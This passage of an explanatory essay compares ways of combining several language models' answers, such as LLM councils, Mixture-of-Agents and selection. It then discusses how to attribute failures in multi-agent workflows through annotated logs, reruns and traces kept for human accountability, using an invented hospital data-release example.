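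In the film experiment, a model had to extract the opinions from the reviews, and its mistakes carried over into the merged result. With three personas, the program can ask each for a yes or no on every question and save the answers next to the full opinions. Ordinary code can then check whether the majority answers are compatible before a model writes the summary, and print a table of the answers beside it. The hospital's board could see from its table that the lawyer and the statistician oppose publication for different reasons, and have someone check both the consent forms and the risk of identifying patients.

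## A council that saves its intermediate analysis

The hospital's board can check a summary against a small table because its advisers answered only three yes-or-no questions. A long research answer may contain dozens of figures, sources and reservations, so a program needs another way to keep track of them. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Standard Council, a workflow that blends the answers of three different models. A model first writes a detailed analysis of the answers, which the workflow saves, and a second call then writes the final text. But *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) reports that blending does much worse than picking one answer and leaving it unchanged.

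### Earlier ways of blending answers

In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) arranged models in layers. Every model in a layer reads all the answers from the layer before and writes a new one, and the user receives the last model's text. With six open models in three layers, the method scored 65.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 grader compares each answer with one from GPT-4. GPT-4o alone scored 57.5 per cent.

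Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, asked whether the models need to differ. Their Self-MoA draws six answers from the strongest of the six models and blends them. It scored 65.7 per cent, against 59.1 for a two-layer blend of all six models. Mixing models adds variety but also brings in weaker answers, and the blend was very sensitive to the quality of its inputs.

Andrej Karpathy published a simpler program called LLM Council in November 2025. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) quotes him describing it as a local web app that looks like ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat, four models answer the question, and each then ranks the others' answers without seeing which model wrote them. A chairman model reads the question, the answers and the rankings, and writes the reply. The program stores its data in plain files on the user's computer. The rankings apply to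 whole answers, so they don't show which claims the chairman took from which model.

### What the analyst writes down

Standard Council replaces the rankings with an analysis and keeps the original answers from the final writer.

1. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answer the question separately. These answers are the candidates.
2. An analyst, Grok 4.6, reads the question and the candidates, labelled A, B and C, and writes the analysis.
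3. A second call to Grok 4.6 reads the question and the analysis, and writes the final answer.

If $X$ is the question, $C$ the three candidates, $Z$ the analysis and $Y$ the final answer, then

$$Z=A(X,C),\qquad Y=W(X,Z).$$

The candidates $C$ do not appear in the second formula, so the writer can learn about them only through $Z$.

The analyst's instructions require seven parts: the requirements of the task, the candidates' claims and evidence, points where they agree or complement one another, disagreements, calculations and assumptions, named sources, and a full outline of the answer. They also state that agreement does not establish truth and require reasons for excluding a claim. The analyst may leave a disagreement open, whereas the summariser in the crisis committees had no way to report one. The analysis averages 7,150 words, about 1.5 times the length of the final answer. None of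 the models could search the web or open files, so the analyst could compare claims but not check them against outside sources.

### Finding where a detail went missing

If the hospital used this workflow, a reader could look for the lawyer's data-use agreement in all three saved texts and tell which step added, kept or dropped it.

| Lawyer's answer | Saved analysis | Final answer | What happened |
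|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Present | Both steps kept it |
| Present | Present | Missing | The writer dropped it |
| Present | Missing | Missing | The analyst dropped it |
| Present | Missing | Present | The analyst dropped it and the writer supplied it again |
| Missing | Present | Present | The analyst added it |
| Missing | Missing | Present | The writer added it |

In the fourth row, the writer must have drawn the detail from its training or inferred it from the question. Someone who compared only the first and last texts would wrongly conclude that the detail had passed through the workflow.

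When one call does all the combining, a detail missing from the answer must have been lost in that call, but the reader still can't tell whether the model overlooked it or rejected it.

One of the cases that Wu and colleagues trace concerns insurance for investigative journalism in the Balkans. The benchmark gives up to 4 points for ranking the insurers. GPT and Gemini each received 3, but the council received only 1. The exclusions listed in the saved analysis include "Any ranking of Hiscox/Chubb as 'best' without a wording comparison", so the analyst left the ranking out deliberately, and the final answer gives conditional advice instead. This may have been the right decision despite the lost points, because none of the models had compared the policies' wording.

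Another loss on the same task is harder to trace to one step. The analyst listed information to request about past claims, such as how long the insurer took to provide a lawyer. The writer kept the list almost word for word, but the writer's version scored 2, while the candidates' versions scored 3, 4 and 3. According to the judge, the answer should have requested case studies from insurers under a non-disclosure agreement. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower score to the writer's wording. But the passage they quote from the analysis doesn't contain that request either, so the analyst may have dropped it.

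The analysis can also carry a warning about a number into the final answer. For a question about New Zealand's structural-steel market, GPT supplied a table of employment by year, and Claude suggested ways to estimate figures that official statistics lack. The analyst told the writer to "Present A's year table as a triangulation range, not official", and the final answer did so. The council scored 88.1 on this task, and the best candidate scored 81.7. The trace shows where the table and the warning came from, but not whether the employment figures are correct.

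### Scores on 100 research tasks

The tasks come from DRACO, a benchmark of research questions in ten fields, including finance, law and medicine. Its questions have 3,934 grading criteria in total. DeepSeek Flash scored each answer from 0 to 4 on every criterion for its task, and the researchers converted the weighted scores to a scale with a maximum of 100.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
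| Grok 4.6 alone | 50.19 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash alone | 62.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 64.81 |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 70.52 |
| One-call blending by Grok | 69.12 |
| Standard Council | 70.98 |
| Best candidate for each task, chosen after scoring | 72.35 |

The council has no detectable lead over Claude. The difference is 0.47 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.69 to 1.61, and each scored higher on 49 tasks. Counting the candidates, the council generated almost three times as many output tokens as Claude alone. It could still be useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best, since it beat both GPT and Gemini on more than 85 of the 100 tasks.

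The council's lead over one-call blending is 1.87 points, with an interval from 0.33 to 3.48. This lead depends on including tasks where the two methods' answers had different version labels. Grok's provider returned a label with every answer, and all the council's answers were labeled "grok-4.6-build". The one-call blends, generated three days later, had that label on only 68 tasks. On those 68, blending beat the council by 1.69 points, with an interval from 0.62 to 2.80.

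Judging from the averages, the council led by about 9.4 points on the other 32 tasks, where the two methods returned different labels, and it won 29 of them. Its entire advantage comes from these tasks. The model may have changed between the two runs, although the labels alone can't establish this, and the researchers split the tasks only after seeing the data. The council also used two calls and about three times as many output tokens for its part of the work. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether writing an analysis first improves the answer.

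### Points that only one candidate made

Wu and colleagues also counted how many of the benchmark's positive criteria survived. A candidate meets a criterion if it scores at least 3 out of 4 on it. The group definitions determine the average-candidate column below. For example, if exactly one of three candidates meets each criterion in a group, the average candidate meets a third of them.

| Candidates meeting the criterion | Criteria | Average candidate | One-call blending | Standard Council |
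|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1,585 | 100% | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| Two | 582 | 66.7% | 79.6% | 85.7% |
| One | 419 | 33.3% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| None | 933 | 0% | 2.4% | 2.3% |

The council met 214 of the 419 criteria that only one candidate had met, losing about half. Picking a candidate at random would have met fewer of them.

A criterion can be lost even when the text remains. The list of insurance claims, for example, fell from 3 or 4 points to 2 although its wording barely changed. Many of the criteria met by a single candidate may also be borderline, so that a slightly different judgement would have changed the count. When only a full score of 4 counted, the council kept 54.9 per cent, so the result doesn't depend much on the cut-off.

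The researchers do not report how many of the 205 lost criteria the analyst dropped and how many the writer dropped. They published the candidates, analyses and final answers, so someone could count both.

### When picking one answer pays

Selecting one answer pays off only if the selector is good enough. Maryanskyy and colleagues calculate how good it has to be from three averages:

- $B$ is the quality of the best single model's answers.
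- $M$ is the quality of all the team's answers, which is what random selection would give.
- $O$ is the quality of the best answer to each question, which is what perfect selection would give.

The best answer may come from a different model each time, so $O$ can be higher than $B$. Let $s$ be the quality of the selector, from 0 for random selection to 1 for perfect selection. The chosen answers then have an average quality of

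$$Q=M+s(O-M).$$

Selection beats the best single model if $Q>B$. Setting $Q$ equal to $B$ gives the threshold:

$$s^*=\frac{B-M}{O-M}.$$

Suppose the best model averages 7 out of 10, the team averages 6, and the best answer to each question averages 9. Then

$$s^*=\frac{7-6}{9-6}=\frac13.$$

A selector with $s=0.2$ gives an average of 6.6, so the user would do better with the best model alone. One with $s=0.5$ gives 7.5. If the best model averaged 8 instead and the other two figures stayed the same, the threshold would rise to two thirds.

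The formula for $Q$ is the definition of $s$ rearranged, so it holds for any selector, although the paper presents it as a modelling assumption. It predicts something only if a selector's $s$ stays about the same from one set of questions to another.

### Selection against blending

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested five combinations of team and method on 42 tasks, including coding, ethics, mathematics and creative writing. Depending on the method, a panel of judges (Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek) picked an answer, Sonnet blended the answers in one call, or the models that wrote the answers voted on them. The judges then compared each result with a single answer from Claude Opus. The win rate counts a tie as half a win, so 0.5 means no advantage.

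| Team | Method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selection by judges | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Vote by the three models | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blending | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Three copies of Opus | Selection by judges | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Selection by judges | 0.929 | 0.726 |

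The original judges had a conflict of interest because they evaluated answers they had picked themselves, so two models that had not taken part in the selection repeated the comparisons. The main results kept the same order, but the effects shrank by 53 to 67 per cent. The paper describes this as a fall in win rates, but the percentages match the fall in the differences between methods. For example, selection's lead over blending fell from 0.631 to 0.299, or by 53 per cent. Some of the shrinkage may come from ties, since one of the new judges declared a tie in about half of its comparisons and the other in about three quarters.

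Selection also needed to be compared with using the best single model for every question. Opus was the only baseline, and the judges might simply have preferred GPT-5.4 or Gemini to Opus. If so, always using that model would also have produced a high win rate. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners for BioASQ Phase A+/B*, recommend comparing every selector with the best single model. Their own selector did slightly worse than that model on two kinds of biomedical question.

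The team with Haiku, a weaker model, did best. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak answer makes the best one easier to recognise. But Haiku replaced GPT-5.4, so removing GPT-5.4 could also explain the result. The comparison was also not part of the original plan.

### Why the two studies disagree

The formula helps locate the disagreement. Maryanskyy and colleagues assume that blending is no better than random selection, with $s$ close to 0. Their low win rate fits this assumption, but the DRACO results do not. In the DRACO results, $M$ is 65.99, $B$ is 70.52 and $O$ is 72.35, so the threshold is about 0.71. One-call blending scored as well as a selector with $s=0.49$ would, and the council scored as well as one with $s=0.78$. These values are approximate because the highest of three scores partly reflects the judge's errors in that answer's favour.

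**The task and its scoring** could explain much of the difference. DRACO gives credit for each useful point, which favours answers that collect points from several sources. A judge comparing whole answers may prefer one that makes a clear argument, especially in fiction or a mathematical proof. Galat and Rizoiu give an example where the correct answer is A and C, but one model answers A and B and the other B and C. Selecting either list gives one correct item, while merging them gives both but keeps the wrong item B. In their biomedical test, merging three models' lists found 65.3 per cent of the correct items, compared with 64.4 for the best single model. But merging added wrong items, and its combined score for completeness and accuracy was lower, at 61.9 against 65.2.

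Blending can produce an answer better than every candidate, which selection can't do. The council scored higher than the best candidate on 42 of the 100 DRACO tasks, although some of these higher scores may come from inconsistent scoring.

The two studies also used different **blending methods**, with different models (Sonnet and Grok) and different instructions. The saved analysis can't be the main explanation, since one-call blending also did fairly well on DRACO. The original Mixture-of-Agents paper, by Wang and colleagues, compared blending with a model that selected one answer and found blending clearly better on AlpacaEval. Maryanskyy and colleagues overlook this comparison when they suggest that earlier Mixture-of-Agents studies reached conflicting results because none of them varied the method of combining answers. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites evidence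 that blended answers often just copy one of the inputs, so blending and selection can overlap in practice.

A selector needs a **judge** to choose the answer, and researchers need one to measure the result. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that models judging research agents were less accurate when they had to find the correct run among several flawed ones than when they compared it with one alternative at a time. Judges' preferences can also differ from the user's. When Karpathy read book chapters with his council, the models consistently praised GPT-5.1's answers, but he found them too wordy and preferred Gemini's.

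A direct test would be to have a judge select one candidate for each task from the 300 saved DRACO candidates, and to score the selections with the same criteria. The selector would need an $s$ above about 0.71 to beat Claude.

### What carries over to personas of one model

Both studies combine different models, whereas most of the workflows in the earlier cases give one model several roles, so the scores and win rates don't apply to those workflows. The 51.1 per cent figure doesn't either, because personas of one model may make fewer unique points. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) found that, in 120 simulated policy debates, using a different model for each value perspective reduced artificial agreement more than prompts alone could.

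The threshold formula still applies. If the personas' answers are all equally good, $O$ equals $M$ and even a perfect selector gains nothing. The three copies of Opus came close to this, since the independent judges declared a tie in all 756 of their comparisons. But the copies all had the same prompt, and personas with different roles might give more varied answers. A designer can test this by scoring a sample of answers and comparing $O$ with $M$.

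Blending one model's answers may help even when selecting among them does not. When Li and colleagues used the same model to write four answers and blend them, its AlpacaEval score rose from 76.7 to 78.5 per cent, and a second model's rose from 72.4 to 75.0. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) reports that blending one model's repeated answers beat selecting among them on HealthBench, a test of health advice. Neither result involved personas, so measuring any gain from assigning roles would require a separate comparison with repeated answers from the same prompt.

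The method for locating a lost detail works whether the lawyer and the statistician are two models or one, because it depends only on which texts each call reads.

### What each method leaves to trace

| Method | Source of the wording | What the answer left out | Recorded reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | One known candidate | Everything found only in the other candidates | The judges' verdicts |
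| One-call blending | The blending model | Found by comparing the answer with the candidates | Usually none |
| Blending through a saved analysis | The writer | Found by comparing all three stages | The analyst's explanations, where it gives them |

When judges select one persona's answer, the recorded reasons for their choice may be weak. In the main selection condition, the three original judges agreed only slightly more than they would by chance, with a kappa of 0.095, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An investigator could trace the hospital's answer to the statistician persona and still find no shared reason for preferring it to the lawyer's.

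Blending prompts often remove the signs of where a claim came from. The prompt in *Thomson* (2026) tells the model not to refer to the candidates, because phrases such as "combining the best of both responses" otherwise appear in the answer. Standard Council's writer has a similar instruction. Readers of its answer can trace claims to their sources only if they also receive the analysis, where the labels A, B and C connect claims to candidates. The analyst writes those labels as free text and can get them wrong, so an investigator should check them against the candidates. The analyst's stated reason for excluding a claim may also differ from the actual cause.

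The hospital could combine the two methods by publishing one persona's draft unchanged and attaching the analyst's list of points that only the other personas made. The board would then know which persona wrote the draft and could see the data-use agreement even if the draft omitted it. Neither study tested this arrangement.

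## Finding the responsible step in a failed run

A reader who has all three of Standard Council's saved texts can see which step dropped a detail. Finding the step that made a whole run fail is harder, because a failed run usually contains several mistakes, some of them harmless. In the pipeline of planner, executor and critic, a program could assign blame by comparing each stage's answer with the correct one. Longer runs consist of plans, searches and messages that have no answer key. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore had experts read the logs of failed runs and mark the agent and step responsible. The language models they tested rarely identified the same step.

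### The decisive error

Their benchmark, Who&When, has 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. A program generated 126 of these systems, each for one question, and their logs are 5 to 10 steps long. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, about 27 minutes per log.

The experts were looking for the decisive error. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected. A mistake is decisive if correcting it turns failure into success. If there are several, the benchmark takes the earliest:

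$$t^*=\min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}.$$

Suppose the hospital may publish its patient data only if an outsider could identify fewer than 50 patients. The true number is 412, but the workflow's advice is to publish.

| Step | Persona | Action | Would correcting this step alone rescue the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for a count of identifiable patients but names the wrong file | No, step 2 uses the right file anyway |
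| 2 | Statistician | Finds the right file and runs the count, which returns 412 | There is no mistake |
| 3 | Statistician | Reports 41 identifiable patients | Yes |
| 4 | Lawyer | Concludes that 41 is below the limit and recommends publication | There is no mistake, given the figure it received |
| 5 | Critic | Approves, although its input includes the count of 412 | Yes |

Steps 3 and 5 are both decisive, so the label is step 3 and the statistician.

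The table assumes that the later personas simply carry on from the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues write that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make the planner's wrong file name decisive, because correcting it would make every later step right. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the run continue from the correction, which is the more useful reading.

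### Three ways to search a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three methods, mainly with GPT-4o. The accuracies below are averages over the generated and hand-crafted logs, and over tests with and without the correct answer to the original question. The token counts are for the hand-crafted logs.

| Method | What the model reads | Correct agent | Correct step | Tokens per log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
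| Random guess | Nothing | 20.6% | 11.6% | – |
| All at once | The whole log in one call | 53.5% | 8.7% | 17,100 |
| Step by step | The log up to the current step, with one call per step until it reports an error | 32.1% | 14.2% | 87,700 |
| Binary search | The whole log, then whichever half it suspects, and so on down to one step | 40.5% | 13.6% | 34,700 |

The best averages in this first study were 53.5 per cent for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step, but no single method achieved both. The step figure is barely better than guessing. On the generated logs, when the models did not have the correct answer, all three methods found the step less often (13.5 to 16.6 per cent) than a random guess would (19.1 per cent).

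Reading the whole log at once helps a model compare the agents, but the model then has trouble picking out one step in a long text. With the step-by-step method, the model can stop too early. In the hospital's log, it might report the planner's wrong file name and never reach the misread count.

The prompt accounted for some of the low accuracy. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the annotators' guidance. With the correct answer supplied, GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying the responsible step in the hand-crafted logs rose from 6 to 24 per cent.

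The methods were more useful when their results were totaled across many runs. On the hand-crafted logs, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that failed most often. A designer could use such totals to decide which persona to improve first, even if the explanation of any single failure is unreliable.

### Results from 2026

Liao and colleagues' method works backward from the visible failure through the steps that fed information into it. A model marks where an error entered, spread or was corrected, and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps. The model then judges, without rerunning the workflow, which correction would have made the run succeed.

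*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs. It records the input to each call as well as what the agents wrote, while Who&When mostly records only what they wrote. The runs come from three systems: Magentic-One, the program that generated Who&When's other teams, and a single coding agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate components.

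| Test | Correct answer supplied | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated logs, best of the three original methods | No | 51.1% | 16.6% |
| Who&When, generated logs, Liao and colleagues | No | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted logs, best of the three original methods | No | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted logs, Liao and colleagues | No | 74.1% | 32.8% |
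| TraceElephant, reading the trace | No | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| TraceElephant, reading the trace | Yes | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, reading and rerunning | Yes | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The Who&When rows show real progress, since both studies used the same logs and GPT-4o, but much of it came before 2026. According to Liao and colleagues, GraphTracer, a 2025 method that trains a model for the task, had already found the right step in about 44 per cent of the generated logs and 28 per cent of the hand-crafted ones. On the hand-crafted logs, Liao and colleagues' method beat the previous best by two cases out of 58. Their method has rules for recurring disputes, such as whether to blame the author of a plan or the agent that carried it out. These rules may partly teach the model how this benchmark's annotators assign blame, so it would be useful to test the method on other logs.

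The TraceElephant scores are not directly comparable with the others, because the runs and the definition of the responsible step are different. A better comparison is within TraceElephant, where removing the inputs and the system description from the same traces reduced step accuracy from 30 to 17 per cent and agent accuracy from 66 to 54 per cent. The researchers also estimate that at least 21 per cent of Who&When's logs contain too little information for reliable attribution. In the hospital's log, for example, the outputs alone would not show whether the critic had received the count of 412.

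A trace of which agent read what doesn't show which one made the mistake. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) has a model check selected hand-offs and decide whether the receiving step used its source faithfully, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. In one example, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of American presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and later steps repeated the error. Adding information about which step depended on which gave mixed results, but adding the hand-off checks raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of logs tested.

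Some of the 1,228 failed runs in that study come from Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, report that it has 12,326 labels, which researchers made by replaying a run up to a certain point and inserting one error. These labels don't depend on an annotator's opinion, but inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

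### When more than one answer is defensible

Who&When's annotators were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels. They settled these cases by discussion, which produced one label per log but did not necessarily make the alternatives wrong. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the cases again and considered the label uncertain in 14, some of them for more than one reason:

- In nine cases, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own error.
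- In five, the fault lay between two agents. In one run, an orchestrator told a browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.
- In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

GPT-5 matched the label in 53 per cent of the clear cases and 7 per cent of the uncertain ones. Some of the models' "errors" are probably defensible answers, although the groups are small and the uncertain cases may be harder.

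The annotators' instructions also differ from the formal definition. Annotators had to choose the agent that had made the most serious mistake, and then a step by that agent. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose one. An annotator who considers the critic's carelessness more serious than the misread number would choose step 5 in the hospital's log, although step 3 is the earliest decisive error.

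TraceElephant's definition also gives step 5, because it picks the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, and an error is still recoverable if a later persona has the job of catching it. Both labels are useful to the hospital's designer, who needs to know where the wrong number entered and why the check didn't stop it. A benchmark that accepts only one label will mark a good diagnosis as wrong if it gives the other.

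Sometimes no single correction is enough. Suppose there is no critic, and the lawyer persona also uses a limit of 500 instead of 50. It would still recommend publication if only the count were corrected, because 412 is below 500, or if only the limit were corrected, because 41 is below 50. Neither mistake is decisive under the original definition, although together they caused the failure. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to such cases by choosing the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This can help when a partial correction improves the answer, but here either correction alone leaves the advice unchanged, so an accurate report would have to name both steps.

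### Rerunning with one step changed

The annotators read the logs and judged what would have happened if a step had been different, rather than running the experiment that the definition of a decisive error describes. A program that has saved enough of the run can perform that experiment by going back to a step, changing it and letting the personas continue.

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson et al., 2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool that lets people do this by hand. It shows the agents' messages and lets a person pause the run, send a new message, or return to an earlier point and edit an agent's message. Hospital staff could change 41 to 412 at step 3 and see whether the lawyer persona now advises against publication.

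Ma and colleagues automated the process because debugging many runs by hand takes too long. Their program picks a step that may be faulty, edits a message or plan, and reruns the rest. It fixed 18 per cent of failed runs on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, 28 per cent on GAIA, and 49 per cent on a set of mathematics problems with a different agent framework. Several edits could each fix the same run, as in the hospital's log.

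A successful rerun doesn't prove that the edited step caused the failure. Models answer partly at random, so the run might have succeeded without any change. The edit may also give the agents help they didn't have before. An investigator should therefore rerun from the same point several times, both with and without the edit, and compare how often each version succeeds.

In TraceElephant, the method that could test suspected steps by rerunning found the labelled step in only about six more of the 220 traces than the method that just read them. Experts chose the labels by judgement, so this comparison can't show how often a rerun would have corrected the experts.

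### How much one message was worth

Repeated reruns can also measure the effect of a message. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, do this to train teams of models, where the problem of dividing a result among the steps that led to it is called credit assignment. If $h$ is what a persona read, $a$ the message it wrote and $R$ the final score, the credit for the message is

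$$A=\mathbb{E}[R\mid h,a]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid h].$$

The first term is the expected score after this message. The second is the expected score over all the messages the same persona might have written at that point. The program estimates both by having the model write alternative messages and running the rest of the workflow several times from each.

Suppose the statistician persona reports the right count in 70 per cent of reruns and 41 in the other 30 per cent. After the right count, the final advice is correct 95 per cent of the time. After "41", it is correct only when the critic notices the error, which happens 10 per cent of the time. The credit for writing "41" is

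$$0.10-(0.70\times 0.95+0.30\times 0.10)=-0.595.$$

The wrong number is already in the conversation when the critic writes, and the expected score is only 0.10. The critic's approval of the advice lowers the expected score to 0, so the credit for the approval is −0.10. Most of the blame belongs to the statistician persona.

This result depends on how badly the critic usually performs. If the critic approved everything, its credit would be zero, because each approval would be no worse than its usual message, even though a competent critic would have prevented the failure. The formula suits training, where the model learns from differences between its own messages, but an investigator also has to compare the critic with the standard it was supposed to meet.

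On mathematics problems with a team of two agents, four reruns per message were enough to rank alternative messages much as 16 fresh reruns did, with a rank correlation of 0.69. A model trained to predict the messages' value reached 0.29. Ranking messages is harder in longer workflows. When the researchers split the reruns from the first step into two halves and ranked the messages using each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 with two agents but 0.01 in a chain of ten, because the choice of opening message had almost no effect on the long chain's final score.

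### When a rerun is faithful to the original

According to *The Trace Is the State*, a rerun gives an unbiased estimate if the program restores everything that affects what happens next or, where something is random, redraws it from the same probabilities. If something relevant is neither restored nor redrawn, the estimate is not guaranteed to be unbiased. This can happen when a website has changed since the run or an agent kept a memory outside the trace.

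Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that even a careful copy of a run's state can be incomplete. They saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state several times. No language model took part, so the only randomness came from the tools. The restored copies differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20 per cent of the time. The copies always behaved like one another, so a developer who compared them only with each other would have missed the problem. The saved state did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

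The differences never changed the final result in this experiment, so they may matter less in practice than the counts suggest. A run may also be impossible to repeat exactly when the model runs on a provider's servers. In that case, an investigator can compare success rates over many reruns, which is enough to show that a step made failure more likely.

Editing the conversation also can't undo what a run did outside it. If the workflow has already published the patient data, changing the statistician's message doesn't withdraw them. The hospital should run such tests on a copy that has no access to the real publishing system.

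### From the critic to a person

Suppose the reruns show that the critic persona should have stopped the hospital's publication. Like the lawyer persona, the critic can't be held accountable for the result. If one model plays every role, the critic isn't even a separate piece of software. Further reruns can narrow down the cause.

| Possible cause | Rerun that would test it | Who could have prevented it |
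|---|---|---|
| The role prompt asked only for a check of the reasoning | Ask the critic to check the figures too | The author of the prompt |
| The model often misreads figures | Give the same input to another model | The designer who chose the model, or its provider |
| The critic did not receive the count | Add the count to its input | The designer who decided what each persona reads |
| The critic usually catches such errors but missed this one | Repeat the call without changes | The designer or hospital that relied on a single check |

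In the invented log, the critic received the count, which rules out the third cause. More than one of the other causes may apply. Asking the critic for its reasons would not establish which, because a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

Tracing a bad result to a responsible person was difficult long before language models existed. In a 1980 article on public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it can be hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible. Thompson argued that individuals should answer for their own contributions, and he rejected placing the blame on whoever is in charge or on the organisation as a whole.

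Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her main examples is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after failures by more than one party. She lists the habit of blaming the computer as a separate obstacle to accountability. Blaming a persona, as in "the critic approved it", is a new form of this habit, and it is more persuasive because the persona sounds like a colleague.

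Personas can make it look as if more or fewer people contributed to an answer than actually did. One designer may have written the prompts for the planner, statistician, lawyer and critic. But a single line from the critic may depend on the person who wrote its prompt, the company that trained the model, the employee who set the limit of 50 and the team that maintains the patient database.

The problem of two mistakes also arises among the people who set up the workflow. If one employee put the wrong limit into the lawyer's prompt and another chose a model that misreads figures, each can truthfully say that correcting their own mistake would not have prevented the publication. On Thompson's view, each still has to answer for their own mistake if they could have known about it and avoided it.

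### What the trace has to contain

Three parties may have to answer for the hospital's result. The designer built the workflow, the deployer (here the hospital) decided to use it on patient data, and the user asked the question and acted on the answer. A trace can help hold them accountable only if it connects each step to their decisions.

| What to save | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The request, with the name of the person who made it | Whether the user left out or misstated something |
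| The full input and output of every call, including the role prompt | Whether a persona had the information it needed |
| The model version, its settings and, where possible, the state of any random process | Whether the failure recurs when someone repeats the step |
| The version of the workflow, and each choice of speaker, filter or summary | Whether the design kept information from a persona |
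| Tool calls with their results, versions and side effects, and the contents of any memory | Whether a data source was wrong, and what the run changed in the outside world |
| Each human approval or edit, with the person's name and what they could see | Whether someone had a real opportunity to stop the result |
| The person responsible for each prompt, rule and data source | Who can explain a decision and change it |

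Most of the technical items appear in TraceElephant's records or among the conditions for an exact rerun in *The Trace Is the State*. TraceElephant's list of fields identifies agents but not people, which is reasonable for a debugging benchmark. A deployer has to add the names of the people responsible, and should do so before the first run, because agreeing on who was responsible for a decision is much harder after it has gone wrong.

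If a manager at the hospital saw only the sentence "41 patients are identifiable, the critic has approved", their approval shows that they trusted the workflow, not that they checked the count. Holding the manager responsible for missing the error would be unfair unless the screen also showed the figure of 412 or a way to look it up. The manager could still have to explain why they approved a release of patient data on so little evidence, and the hospital could have to explain why it designed the approval that way.

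Edited reruns should be stored in separate records that link to the original and name the editor. Otherwise a repaired conversation could replace the one that led to the publication. The trace will contain patient data, since it includes the results of the database queries. The hospital therefore has to restrict who can read it and decide how long to keep it. It also has to make sure that someone independent of the workflow's designer can get access when a patient complains.
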